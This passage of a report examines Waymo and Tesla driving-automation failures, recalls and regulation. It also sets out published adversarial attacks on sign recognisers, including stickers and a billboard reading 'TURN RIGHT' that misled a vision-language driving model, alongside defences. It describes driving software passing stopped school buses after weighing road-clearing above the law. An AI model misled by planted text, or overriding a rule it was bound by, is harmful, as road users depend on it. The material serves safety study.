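| December 2025 | Stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing | 12 police citations | 3,067 | Software update, which NHTSA is now reviewing |
| May 2026 | Don't drive into water too deep to cross | 1 | 3,791 | Limits on roads and weather, with a software fix to follow |
| June 2026 | Stay out of closed freeway lanes | 13 | 3,871 | Software update |
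| November 2026 | Stay out of closed freeway lanes | 11 | 4,488 | No freeway driving, with a software fix to follow |
| November 2026 | Obey an officer who is directing traffic | 1 collision | 4,488 | Software update |

The vehicle counts overlap, since each recall covered most or all of the same growing fleet.

### School buses

NHTSA began investigating on October 17, 2025, after a news report from Atlanta about a Waymo car passing a school bus. According to NHTSA's letter to Waymo, the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car came from a side street on the right of the bus and passed in front of it.

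In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a software release that it widely deployed in mid-September 2025. The release changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and continued while the bus's stop arm was still out.

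In these cases the car had recognised the bus and begun to yield. The fault lay in how the software weighed one rule against another. The filing contains no formula, but a simplified one shows how a change in prediction can make the car break a rule that nobody has changed. Let p be the car's estimated probability that it is blocking the bus, B the penalty the software assigns to blocking it, and V the penalty for passing it. The expected penalty is pB for waiting and V for driving on, so the car drives on when pB exceeds V. Suppose B is 10 and V is 6. If p is 0.5, the penalty for waiting is 5 and the car stays. If a new prediction model raises p to 0.7, the penalty for waiting rises to 7 and the car drives on.

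Waymo's update stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the road over the duty to stay stopped. In the simplified version, the car waits while the lights flash, whatever the value of p. Waymo installed the update on all affected cars between November 5 and November 17, 2025. It reported 12 police citations and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had by then documented 19 violations. In one, the car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. On November 24, Tanya Topka, an NHTSA official, asked the company whether it would do so and also asked about a software fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal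 school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district counted five incidents in November, after Waymo had told it of software updates. Cars were still receiving the final update until November 17, so those five incidents alone don't show that it failed.

Stronger evidence came on November 6, 2026, when NHTSA opened a recall query (an inquiry into whether a remedy has worked) covering 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA stated that most of the incidents it had identified took place after November 17, 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the query is not a finding against Waymo and that the total number of incidents is not public.

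Without that total, nobody outside can tell how far the fix fell short. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update, while the period after it covers almost a year and a larger fleet. If, hypothetically, there were 20 incidents in the first 8 weeks and 25 in the next 30 school weeks, most would have happened after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by two thirds. But even a lower rate would break the rule that a driver never passes the bus.

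Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, though a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act on it. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, had earlier said that the cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week (Education Week, 2026). That can be true even if the cars regularly break the law. If they met 2,000 buses a week and handled 99.9% of those encounters correctly, they would still pass two buses illegally every week. Waymo also said that the update made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, but the law sets a stricter standard than that.

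Human help has not always prevented a violation. According to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a car stopped behind a school bus in January 2026 and then drove on because a remote worker had mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. The law requires drivers to obey the bus's signals even if they see no children. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a January 12 incident in Austin and similar ones there, and intends to issue safety recommendations.

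### The flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. The car detected water it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow but not stop for floodwater on faster roads. As with the school buses, the sensors had detected what was there, but the software chose the wrong response. Slowing down is reasonable for a puddle but only delays the loss of control in deep water, and the car could not tell for certain which it faced.

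Waymo restricted its service on the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. When it filed the recall in May, it was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA told it to amend the filing once it had one. In November, Head Topics still described the technical fix as unfinished.

### Closed freeway lanes

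Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in late 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a construction zone, and on April 19 five more did the same. The closures had been planned, but the cars didn't recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how well the cars recognised closures.

On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and into active construction. According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS San Francisco that on a ride that May, his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights while police followed it. He remembered telling his fiancée,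 "We're going to die right here in the Waymo" (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day and filed a recall in June. The software update helped the cars recognize construction zones, prioritized those zones over other freeway hazards and made the cars slow down if they might be in one. Waymo also made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone. Every driverless car had the update by June 29. The cars first returned to freeways on June 25 according to the filing, but in July according to press accounts.

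Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Waymo filed a new recall on November 19 and said that, in unusual circumstances, a car may enter a closed lane and continue along it. It was still working on the remedy at the end of the month.

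Waymo emphasises that none of the eleven incursions caused a collision or an injury, but eleven is too few to show that the risk is low. If each incursion carried the same independent chance of a collision, c, the probability of eleven without one would be (1 − c)^11, which stays above 5% for any c up to about 24%. The record therefore can't rule out a collision risk that high. Several cars entered the same closure together, which makes the evidence even weaker. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, expects that the cars would usually avoid hitting anything, but notes that road workers may be relying on the lane being closed.

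### Hand signals and the police traffic break

The other recall of November 19 followed a collision on May 8, 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the intersection looked clear. It moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, which probably describes the same event, records a collision in Austin at 8 miles per hour, with property damage and no reported injuries. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on November 6.

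An officer's order to stop still applies when a truck hides the officer from view, and it ends when the officer waves the driver on. The software therefore can't rely only on the present scene. It has to store the order and decide when it has expired. If it drops the order too soon, the car moves off, as this one did, and if it keeps the order too long, the car stays stopped after the officer has left.

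On the day Waymo finished that update, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that a crew could clear debris. In a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Another Waymo car sped past stopped traffic and tried to get round the patrol cars, and several officers had to block it with their vehicles, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

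### The San Francisco power cut

Cars can also break a rule by being too cautious. In December 2025 a fire caused a large power cut in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a stop sign and take turns. Waymo's cars could do this, but some first requested confirmation from remote staff, and so many requests arrived at once that the cars sat waiting in the road. Head Topics reports that stalled cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo suspended its service, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually.

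Remote assistance works well when cars need help one at a time. In a hypothetical example, ten workers can each answer two requests a minute. If 300 cars request help within five minutes, the workers answer 100 of them in that time, and the last car waits another ten minutes. A power cut, flood or earthquake makes many cars need help at once, so remote assistance works least well in emergencies, when it is needed most.

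### Why such failures come back

Temporary road layouts are a clear case of distribution shift. A lane may be closed for a single night, and each crew arranges its cones, signs and trucks a little differently. Waymo can add planned closures to its maps, but no map shows a traffic break. Hogan recalls that when he first met one in California, he didn't know what it was, but he slowed down because a police officer was swerving ahead with lights on and plainly didn't want him to pass. He worked out the purpose of the manoeuvre without having seen an example. A rule that the car must never pass a police car with its lights on would strand it behind every officer who has pulled somebody over on the shoulder.

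Each repair also tends to address only some of the ways a car can break a traffic rule. In April the cars missed signs on ramps, and Waymo improved their response to ramp and freeway closures. In May they drove between cones into closed lanes from the next lane. By November they had an update for cones and construction, but they still entered closed lanes. The school-bus update fixed one cause of violations, in which the car recognised the bus but then overrode the requirement to wait. It could not prevent violations by a car that misjudged whether the lights were flashing or received a wrong answer from a person.

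Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so even rare variants turn up often. The eleven incursions in the 40 days to November 9 amount to roughly one in every 260,000 trips overall, and the rate is higher among trips that used a freeway.

Confirming a repair of such a rare fault takes many trips. By the method Kalra and Paddock used for deaths, Waymo would need about 780,000 trips without an incursion to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. It would need about 7.8 million such trips, or about 15 weeks of its whole service, to be equally confident that the rate had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level. Both figures assume that the mix of roads stays the same and that incursions are independent, which they weren't on May 18.

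### Repairing the software or narrowing where it drives

Waymo has responded to these failures in two ways. It changed the software to make its cars respond correctly to school buses and hand signals, and it shrank the operational design domain to keep them off flood-prone roads and freeways. The June recall did both, with a restriction first and new software afterwards.

In formal verification, repair changes the system, while narrowing reduces the set of inputs that the specification covers. Where narrowing works, it is more dependable, since a car that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane. It is also faster. Waymo restricted its service within hours of the San Antonio incident, while a software remedy was still unfinished months later.

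Narrowing the approved conditions does not make the model more robust, though, and it depends on knowing in advance where the trouble will be. Forecasts and maps can identify a low road likely to flood in a storm, but not a street that a burst water main has just flooded. A car that reaches such a street still has to recognise that it has left its approved conditions and stop safely.

Restricting where robotaxis can drive makes the service worse. Without freeways, a robotaxi has to take slower routes, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that this could change the length and price of trips compared with Uber or Lyft. A company can therefore give up a few roads on stormy days far more easily than the freeways of a whole state.

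### California's freeway ban

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from driving on any California freeway without a human driver. It called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV cited the traffic break and the closure near Burlingame, which it described as the latest in a series of incursions going back to May 18. Rules it had adopted on April 28 allowed it to restrict one part of a company's operation without suspending the rest. The same rules let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations.

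The order has no end date. Waymo has to show that it has taken effective corrective action. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV has not published a mileage or error rate that would be enough.

Waymo went further than the order required and also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets (Phoenix, Miami and Austin). Rides on ordinary streets continue, as does freeway testing with trained staff behind the wheel.

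Waymo has called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents". It described the November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. This defence has some merit, because Waymo found the first school-bus case through its own monitoring, decided on a fix within about six weeks, and restricted its service on the day of the flood. Few human drivers who pass a school bus report it to a regulator, and correcting one driver does not correct the rest, whereas Waymo can apply a fix across its fleet.

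Waymo also cites its crash record, but that record excludes freeway miles, so it doesn't address the DMV's concern. It is hard to call the incursions "largely isolated" when there were 24 in seven months, 11 of them after a recall meant to end them. The ban was a reasonable response, and the evidence supports limiting it to freeways.

### Safety cases and standards

The number of trips needed to confirm a repair makes it impractical for Waymo to satisfy the DMV by driving alone, since the public service that could supply the trips is the thing under restriction. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power face a similar problem and use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for returning to freeways might start from the claim that the cars don't enter closed lanes, and support it with narrower claims:

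- The cars recognise a closure from cones, signs or lights, including arrangements absent from their training data.
- The planning software never treats a closed lane as a way round a lesser hazard.
- The maps include planned closures before work begins.
- If a car does enter a closure, it slows and stops before it reaches workers.

Each claim needs its own evidence, such as simulations, closed-track tests with many cone layouts, and records from cars with human drivers on board. Some of the testing can be adversarial, with cone layouts chosen to make the system fail.

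UL 4600, a standard that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover, but it doesn't prescribe a maximum crash rate or a particular road test. It calls for independent assessment and for indicators that show when a claim in the safety case proves false. Driving into a closed lane is such an indicator, even if nobody is hurt. The weakness of this approach is that a company writes its own safety case, and an assessor may overlook the same unusual situation that the company did.

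ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation. The hand-signal collision fits this description. Under the standard, developers classify situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, then search for the unknown hazardous ones and reduce the risk from those they find. San Antonio shows how serious the consequences can be when such situations are discovered during public service. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for components that use AI, including their training data, testing and monitoring after release. It is directly relevant to the school-bus recall, in which a change to one prediction component altered the car's behaviour in a situation it had previously handled properly.

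### What the law requires

None of these standards is compulsory in the United States, and companies do not need federal approval for driving software before they put it on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. NHTSA responds to problems after they occur, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. States decide whether and where driverless cars may operate, so California could close its own freeways to Waymo but not Arizona's. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House in 2026, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case.

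Countries that follow United Nations vehicle regulations generally require vehicles to be approved before sale. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver remains available to take over. A draft that a UN working party approved in January 2026 would extend the rules to automated driving in general. The draft relies on a safety case and on audits of how the manufacturer manages safety.

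Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a vehicle before it may drive itself, and the government has aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The Act's safety principles must be written with the aim that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher bar than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. Separately from safety, the Act requires a vehicle to travel with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A company whose cars passed stopped school buses would therefore have to answer for it even if the cars had never hit anyone.

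## Altered traffic signs, glare and fog

In several Waymo recalls, the car had recognised the school bus or deep water but chosen the wrong response. A car can also fail earlier, by misreading a sign or not detecting the vehicle ahead. The cause may be tampering with the sign, low sun, fog or dust. Researchers have demonstrated the effects of tampering, and NHTSA has investigated real crashes involving glare and fog, one of them fatal.

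### Why a sticker can change the answer

A sign recogniser scores the picture for each kind of sign and reports the kind with the highest score. Near any one picture, a neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels, and this approximation is enough to show why small alterations can change the reported sign. Suppose a stop sign fills 10,000 pixels, "stop" leads "speed limit" by 0.7, and changing one pixel from black to white can shift that gap by 0.01.

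- If every pixel changes by 2/255 (0.0078) in the most harmful direction, the gap shifts by 10,000 × 0.0078 × 0.01 = 0.78, and the answer changes.
- If a sticker covers only 200 pixels but changes each by 0.5, the gap shifts by 200 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1.0, and the answer changes again.

A person sees a sticker on a traffic sign as graffiti and still reads the sign. A neural network can misread it because the network has learned whatever patterns separated the signs in its training pictures, and a sticker can imitate one of those patterns even if it looks meaningless to a person.

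In the best-known demonstration, from 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A research classifier misclassified it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. The team also attacked detectors, which must find a sign in a wider scene before classifying it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed limit signs.

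Attacks on signs either make a real sign undetectable (a hiding attack) or make the car detect a sign that isn't there (an appearing attack). A sticker can make cars miss a stop sign while people nearby may notice nothing wrong, whereas removing the sign would make human drivers miss it too.

### Tests on commercial cars

Almost all the early experiments used research models, so they left open whether the attacks would work on cars that people can buy. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four such cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a study for the 2025 security conference NDSS. The four were among these five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The team agreed with the manufacturers not to say which four.

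The researchers reproduced three published hiding attacks, including Eykholt's. Manufacturers keep their software secret, so the team designed each pattern using two publicly available detectors and tried it on the cars. They drove at 5 miles per hour towards stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour signs on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. They ran every combination of attack, detector, car and sign three times.

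| Car | Sign | Combinations tried | Combinations that hid the sign | Car still remembered a sign after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 6 | 0 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Two combinations hid the stop sign from car C2 in all three runs and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred from one research model to another.

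Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to memory. In a separate test, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. These cars store a detected sign's type and position until they have driven past it.

This memory makes it harder for an attack to hide a sign but easier to create a false one. Suppose a car has m separate chances to register a sign as it approaches, and an attack has probability x of succeeding at each. To hide a sign, the attack has to succeed every time, which has probability x^m. To create a false sign, it has to succeed only once, which has probability 1 − (1 − x)^m. If x is 50% and m is 5, the attack hides a sign about 3% of the time and creates a false one about 97% of the time.

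The researchers applied a version of this calculation to attacks on research detectors, measured at distances of up to 30 metres. Even with full knowledge of the detector, Eykholt's attack hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average. Between 5 and 10 metres it worked in only 10% of frames, and a car with memory would probably have registered the sign there. The calculated success rate for the car's whole approach to the sign was 6.6%. One of the other attacks can either hide a sign or make a false one appear. When transferred to unfamiliar detectors, it had a calculated success rate of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for making one appear. Memory therefore helps protect a car against a hidden stop sign but makes it more likely to brake for a false one.

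The road tests only weakly support memory as the explanation. Every attack failed against C1, the one car without this memory, and both successes came against a car that had it. Differences between the manufacturers' detectors must therefore matter too. A combination that failed three times in a row in the tests could still have a true success rate as high as 63%.

The low speed probably helped the cars. In the researchers' formula, the number of chances to register a sign, m, equals the detection distance divided by the distance the car covers while registering it, so a car at 5 miles per hour has six times as many chances as one at 30. An attack that failed on the rooftop could therefore succeed on a street. The tests measured what the dashboard displayed, but a car that displays no sign might still stop because of a map or an attentive driver.

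Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, although the team tested one model from each of four. The study does show that published attacks can defeat a popular car's stop-sign recognition, and that attacks that work well on research models usually fail on other cars.

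### Driving models that read text

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which combine camera images with a language model. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) says these models are attractive because they can explain their decisions in words and show promise in unexpected situations. Because they can read, they can also be deceived in a simpler way, since an ordinary printed phrase may change what the car does.

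In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), researchers gave such a model views from six cameras and an instruction to drive ahead. A roadside billboard read "TURN RIGHT" with an arrow, and the model selected a right turn. In another scene, the model drove forward as instructed despite a sign that read "Road Closed".

These errors call for opposite corrections. A model that ignored all text would pass the billboard safely but drive into the closed road, and one that followed all text would make the opposite mistake. The model has to work out which text applies to traffic, based on where it is, who probably put it there and whether it fits the rest of the scene. The team's defence, which checks whether text is a real signal or a misleading one, corrected both decisions, but two illustrative scenes are not enough to estimate how often it would fail.

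Vision-language models are also vulnerable to the older kind of attack. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes printable camouflage textures that caused several models to issue wrong driving commands. The same texture worked with different user instructions and different model designs. Attacks are usually harder because a pattern designed for one model fails on others, as happened with most of the commercial cars. If many manufacturers build on similar language models, they may lose some of that protection. All of this work concerns research models, so it suggests a risk for future products but doesn't show a fault in cars on sale.

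### Adding fog and glare to recorded drives

Bad weather is far more common than sabotage, but researchers can't record in fog whenever they need to, and foggy recordings are hard to label because annotators can't see the objects well. A corruption benchmark avoids both problems by adding a simulated disturbance to a clear recording. Researchers choose a drive in which they already know the position of every vehicle and pedestrian, then compare the detector's scores on the original and altered versions.

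Fog is a good example because a short formula describes its main effect. Let J be an object's brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance in metres and β the density of the fog. The brightness that reaches the camera is

I = J·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd)).

In fog with a visibility of about 100 metres, β is about 0.03. For an object 50 metres away, e^(−βd) is 0.22, so the object keeps 22% of its contrast with the fog. At that distance, a dark car of brightness 0.2 in fog of brightness 0.8 appears at brightness 0.67. A benchmark can apply the formula to a whole scene by using recorded lidar data for the distance to each part of the picture.

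Researchers can simulate other conditions in similar ways, by drawing streaks for rain, overexposing part of a picture for glare, deleting lidar points for a weak sensor, or blanking out a camera for a failed one. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 27 types of corruption by Dong and colleagues, covering weather, sensor noise, motion, deformed objects and misaligned sensors.

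Dong and colleagues tested 24 detectors on that set in 2023. Detectors that combined cameras with lidar withstood the corruptions better than others, and camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to damaged images. Motion distortions did the most harm across all the designs. The tests covered cameras and lidar, so they don't measure the value of radar.

Radar should help in fog, because a car's radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, which pass through fog almost unaffected. Lidar does less well because its light has to cross the fog twice. In the example above, the echo from 50 metres away has only about 5% of its clear-air strength, and nearby droplets send back false echoes. Lidar works much better in glare and darkness, because it supplies its own light.

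Scores on corruption benchmarks are hard to turn into crash risks because the benchmarks use recorded drives, in which the car can't slow down when it sees less. Li and colleagues note that an error in one component doesn't necessarily affect the whole car, and they propose simulations that also measure collisions and completed routes. A detector that misses a pedestrian for only one frame may do no harm, but one that loses a stopped car for three seconds on a motorway probably will.

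### Tesla's system in reduced visibility

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. At the same time it introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

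NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD on October 17, 2024, after reports of four crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. In one, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The other three involved Model 3 cars, and one of those reports alleged an injury. NHTSA sought to assess whether FSD could detect reduced visibility and respond properly, whether similar crashes had occurred, and what Tesla had changed.

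NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that investigators had identified nine crashes by March 2026. In the crashes they reviewed, Tesla's FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

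An alert that late is nearly useless. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels 29 metres each second and needs about 60 metres to stop with hard braking on a dry road. If the driver can see 100 metres through the fog, only about 1.4 seconds pass between the first sight of a stationary car and the last moment to start braking. In that time, a driver who has been relying on FSD has to notice the alert, look up, understand the scene and brake. To be useful, the warning has to come when visibility falls, before any obstacle appears.

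The fatal crash took place on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA believes the true number of crashes may be higher, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented consistent identification of such crashes.

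On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and added six recent incidents for review. An engineering analysis is the agency's highest level of investigation and often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The investigation was still open in autumn 2026.

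NHTSA's most detailed questions are in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of July 2 with a deadline of August 12. The agency requests everything related to an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

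There can be legitimate reasons for a quieter alert. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in 100 of every 100,000 minutes of driving, and a detector catches 95 of them but also gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. With 999 false alarms, only about one alert in twelve is real, and drivers may learn to ignore loud alerts. NHTSA wants to know what Tesla tested before the change, and what it did to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility. On the day it sent the letter, the agency closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas, having found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The two problems differ, but the closure suggests that unnecessary caution has so far been less dangerous than a late warning.

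Tesla defended the system during an earnings call in April 2025, saying that a breakthrough called direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture, which could preserve detail near a bright sun. But this method could not restore light that fog had scattered before it reached the lens. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars with the feature.

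The company's other statements go further. Tesla posted that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". But Tesla states in a footnote on its website that the driver must actively supervise. NHTSA has asked whether each claim is accurate. It has good reason to ask, because a driver who believes the system works in a whiteout is less likely to take over in one.

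Tesla also cites its crash rates. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports that cars using FSD travelled between 5.1 and 5.7 million miles per major collision, while Tesla estimates the American average at 699,000. Teslas that people drove manually with active safety features travelled about 2.1 million, and compared with those cars, FSD's advantage falls from roughly sevenfold to about 2.5-fold. Even the smaller advantage is hard to interpret, because drivers choose when to use FSD and may switch it off as the weather worsens. The figures also combine all driving conditions, so they don't show how safe FSD is in fog.

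Human supervision, the last safeguard, may also fail. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed.

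### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

In a post that Jalopnik reproduces, Musk gave two reasons for dropping radar. The first was that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. The second was that since humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, cameras and artificial neural networks are the only way to a general solution. Cameras are also cheap, and each extra sensor can break or slip out of alignment.

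The signal-to-noise argument is correct when sensors are combined badly. Suppose a camera estimates the distance to the car ahead with a typical error of 1 metre in clear weather and 10 metres in fog. Radar has an error of 3 metres in both, and the two sensors' errors are independent. The best combination weights each sensor's estimate by one over the square of its error.

| Method | Typical error in clear weather | Typical error in fog |
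|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Radar alone | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| Equal weights | 1.6 m | 5.2 m |
| Weights chosen for clear weather | 0.95 m | 9.0 m |
| Weights chosen for the current weather | 0.95 m | 2.9 m |

Adding radar makes the clear-weather estimate worse if the sensors are weighted equally, as Musk said. With suitable weights, it makes the estimate slightly better in clear weather and much better in fog. But the software has to detect the fog and change the weights, because radar hardly helps there if the clear-weather weights are kept. A car with several sensors therefore needs degradation detection too, but it has the advantage that growing disagreement between camera and radar is a sign of trouble. Real radar also produces false echoes from bridges and metal signs, which this example leaves out.

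The comparison with human eyes is weaker, because it shows only that vision can be enough to drive as well as people do, and people also crash in fog and low sun. A Jalopnik writer questions why a manufacturer would choose not to sense the road better than a human can, and notes that many ordinary cars already use radar for cruise control. However, the article understates the effect of poor visibility on lidar, since fog scatters laser light.

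The nine crashes don't show whether camera-only driving is workable, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles its cars have driven in such conditions with FSD engaged. NHTSA has requested mileage by driving mode, but those figures would not separate foggy miles from clear ones. The evidence does show that this camera-only system, in the versions involved, failed to detect when it could no longer see. There is a strong case for adding a second kind of sensor to a car that nobody supervises. Cars with extra sensors can still misinterpret a scene, as Waymo's did when they drove into closed lanes despite having cameras, radar and lidar.

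### What each defence covers

Adversarial training makes a sign recogniser more resistant to the kinds of alteration used in training, but somewhat reduces its accuracy on unaltered signs. A new kind of sticker may still make it misread a sign. Similarly, a recogniser trained on simulated fog and rain may still fail when real weather looks different from the simulation.

Sensor fusion helps most against weather. It helps least against stickers on signs, because lidar and radar can detect a sign but are poor at reading what is printed on it. Attackers may also target all the sensors at once, and Li and colleagues cite a successful attack of this kind on a combined system.

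Maps offer better protection for permanent signs. If the map lists a stop sign at a junction, hiding the sign from the camera achieves little, and a stop sign in the middle of a motorway looks suspicious. Maps don't help with signs that a road crew put out this morning, and a car that ignored every unlisted sign would miss real ones. Tracking signs over time has the mixed effect already seen in the commercial cars. Requiring several consistent detections before accepting a sign would make false signs harder to create but real ones easier to hide.

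Certified sign recognisers are guaranteed only against the changes that the proof describes. Verifiers have not yet proved such a guarantee for the verification competition's traffic-sign networks, and a proof for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel would not cover stickers or fog. The sticker in the example above changed 200 pixels by 0.5, and the fog changed the dark car's brightness by 0.47, about 60 times the limit.

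For stickers, researchers define a different set, in which a small region may change in any way and the rest of the picture stays the same. Raising the limit to 0.5 for every pixel would not work, because the set would then include a uniform grey picture with no sign in it. One method classifies the picture many times, each time from a narrow vertical band, and takes a vote. Suppose a picture is 100 columns wide, with one band of 10 columns starting at each column and wrapping round at the edge. A sticker 15 columns wide touches at most 24 of the 100 bands. If "stop" wins by 80 votes to 20, the sticker can at worst make it 56 to 44, so the answer is guaranteed to stay the same whatever is printed on the sticker. Ordinary accuracy is lower, because each vote uses only a narrow band of the picture. The guarantee also does not hold for a poster that covers the whole sign, or for fog, which affects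 every band.

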